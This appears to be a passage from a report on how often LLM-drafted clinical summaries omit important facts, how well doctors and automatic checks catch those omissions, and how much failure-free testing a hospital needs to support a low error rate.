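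Some rates look low because they are calculated per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences with an omission rate of 3.45%. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note had a 3.45% chance of an omission, independently of the others, about half of such notes would have at least one.

Most omissions are probably minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits and reported that the average potential for harm was low. A hospital still has to count serious omissions separately.

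### How many omissions doctors and automatic checks find

A catch rate of 80% also looks optimistic for doctors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained planted errors, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each one, so the catch rate was only 25–35%. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

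The clinicians without flags in Bedi and colleagues' study did better, at 50.4%, but their individual rates were 20%, 63% and 70%. They had been asked to look for missing content and spent about 11 minutes on each review, so doctors in a busy clinic may check less carefully. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unedited, though some may have needed no changes.

There is some evidence for a higher figure. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a cut of 88%. Unlike a wrong word, however, an omission isn't visible on the page, so readers can notice it only if they know what should be there. The review also suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

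Automatic checks have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues removed a known fact from each of 293 notes and asked language models to compare the notes with the consultations. Eight simple designs could not reliably tell these notes from intact ones without raising too many false alarms. The best method first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones.

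When Bedi and colleagues tuned their checker to miss few omissions, it found 89–92% of them. But in the three of their five document sets with the longest sources, it marked 62–72% of the source sentences for review. Hospital A could perhaps reach a 75% detection rate this way, but its staff would have to reread much of each note.

False alarms are also a problem because serious omissions are rare. After the doctors' review, about 4 of every 10,000 summaries in Hospital A still have one. A check that finds three of these four and wrongly flags 6.2% of the other summaries produces about 620 false alarms. Staff would see about 200 false alarms for each correct warning, and may well dismiss the correct one too.

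With a serious omission in 2% of notes, doctors who catch half of them and a check that catches 37% of the rest, the remaining rate is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.0063,

or about 1 in 160. This is not a forecast for any hospital, because the three figures come from different tasks and the last two cover more than serious omissions. But with those catch rates, the model itself could make at most one serious omission in 3,150 notes if Hospital A is to reach its target.

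### Testing the claim

By the bound for failure-free use, Hospital A needs about 30,000 finished summaries without a serious error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such errors is at most 1 in 10,000. Somebody has to compare each summary with its note, and at 11 minutes each that takes 5,500 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. If the reviewers notice only half of the omissions, they need to check about 60,000 summaries.

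Hospital A would probably also fail this test. If its true rate of serious omissions is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none in 30,000 summaries is 5%. To have a 74% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 100,000.

Testing the parts separately takes less work. By the same bound, 1,500 summaries without a serious omission support a claim that the model makes one in at most 1 in 500 summaries. The hospital can then plant omissions in other summaries and send these through both the doctors and the automatic check. If at least one of the two catches each of 60 planted omissions, the share that both miss is at most 5%. Together, the results support a rate of undetected serious omissions of at most 1/500 × 0.05 = 1/10,000, with at least 90% confidence, without assuming that the doctors and the check miss omissions independently. If a few failures occur, the hospital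 needs larger samples.

The planted omissions have to resemble the model's real ones, and they are difficult to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in another form or the note no longer read naturally. Doctors who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual.

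If the provider replaces version 1.3 with version 1.4, the count of failure-free summaries restarts at zero. A hospital that produces 200 summaries a day needs 150 days to collect another 30,000. If the provider retires a version after 16 months, that is nearly a third of the time the version is available.

The doctors' catch rate may also change, even with the same doctors. Suppose version 1.3 mostly left out medicines, which doctors look for, and version 1.4 mostly leaves out allergies mentioned in passing. The new version could make fewer omissions in total while more of them get past the doctors. The hospital therefore also has to repeat its test of the doctors, using planted omissions typical of version 1.4. It can keep the program that compares medicines and doses with the note.
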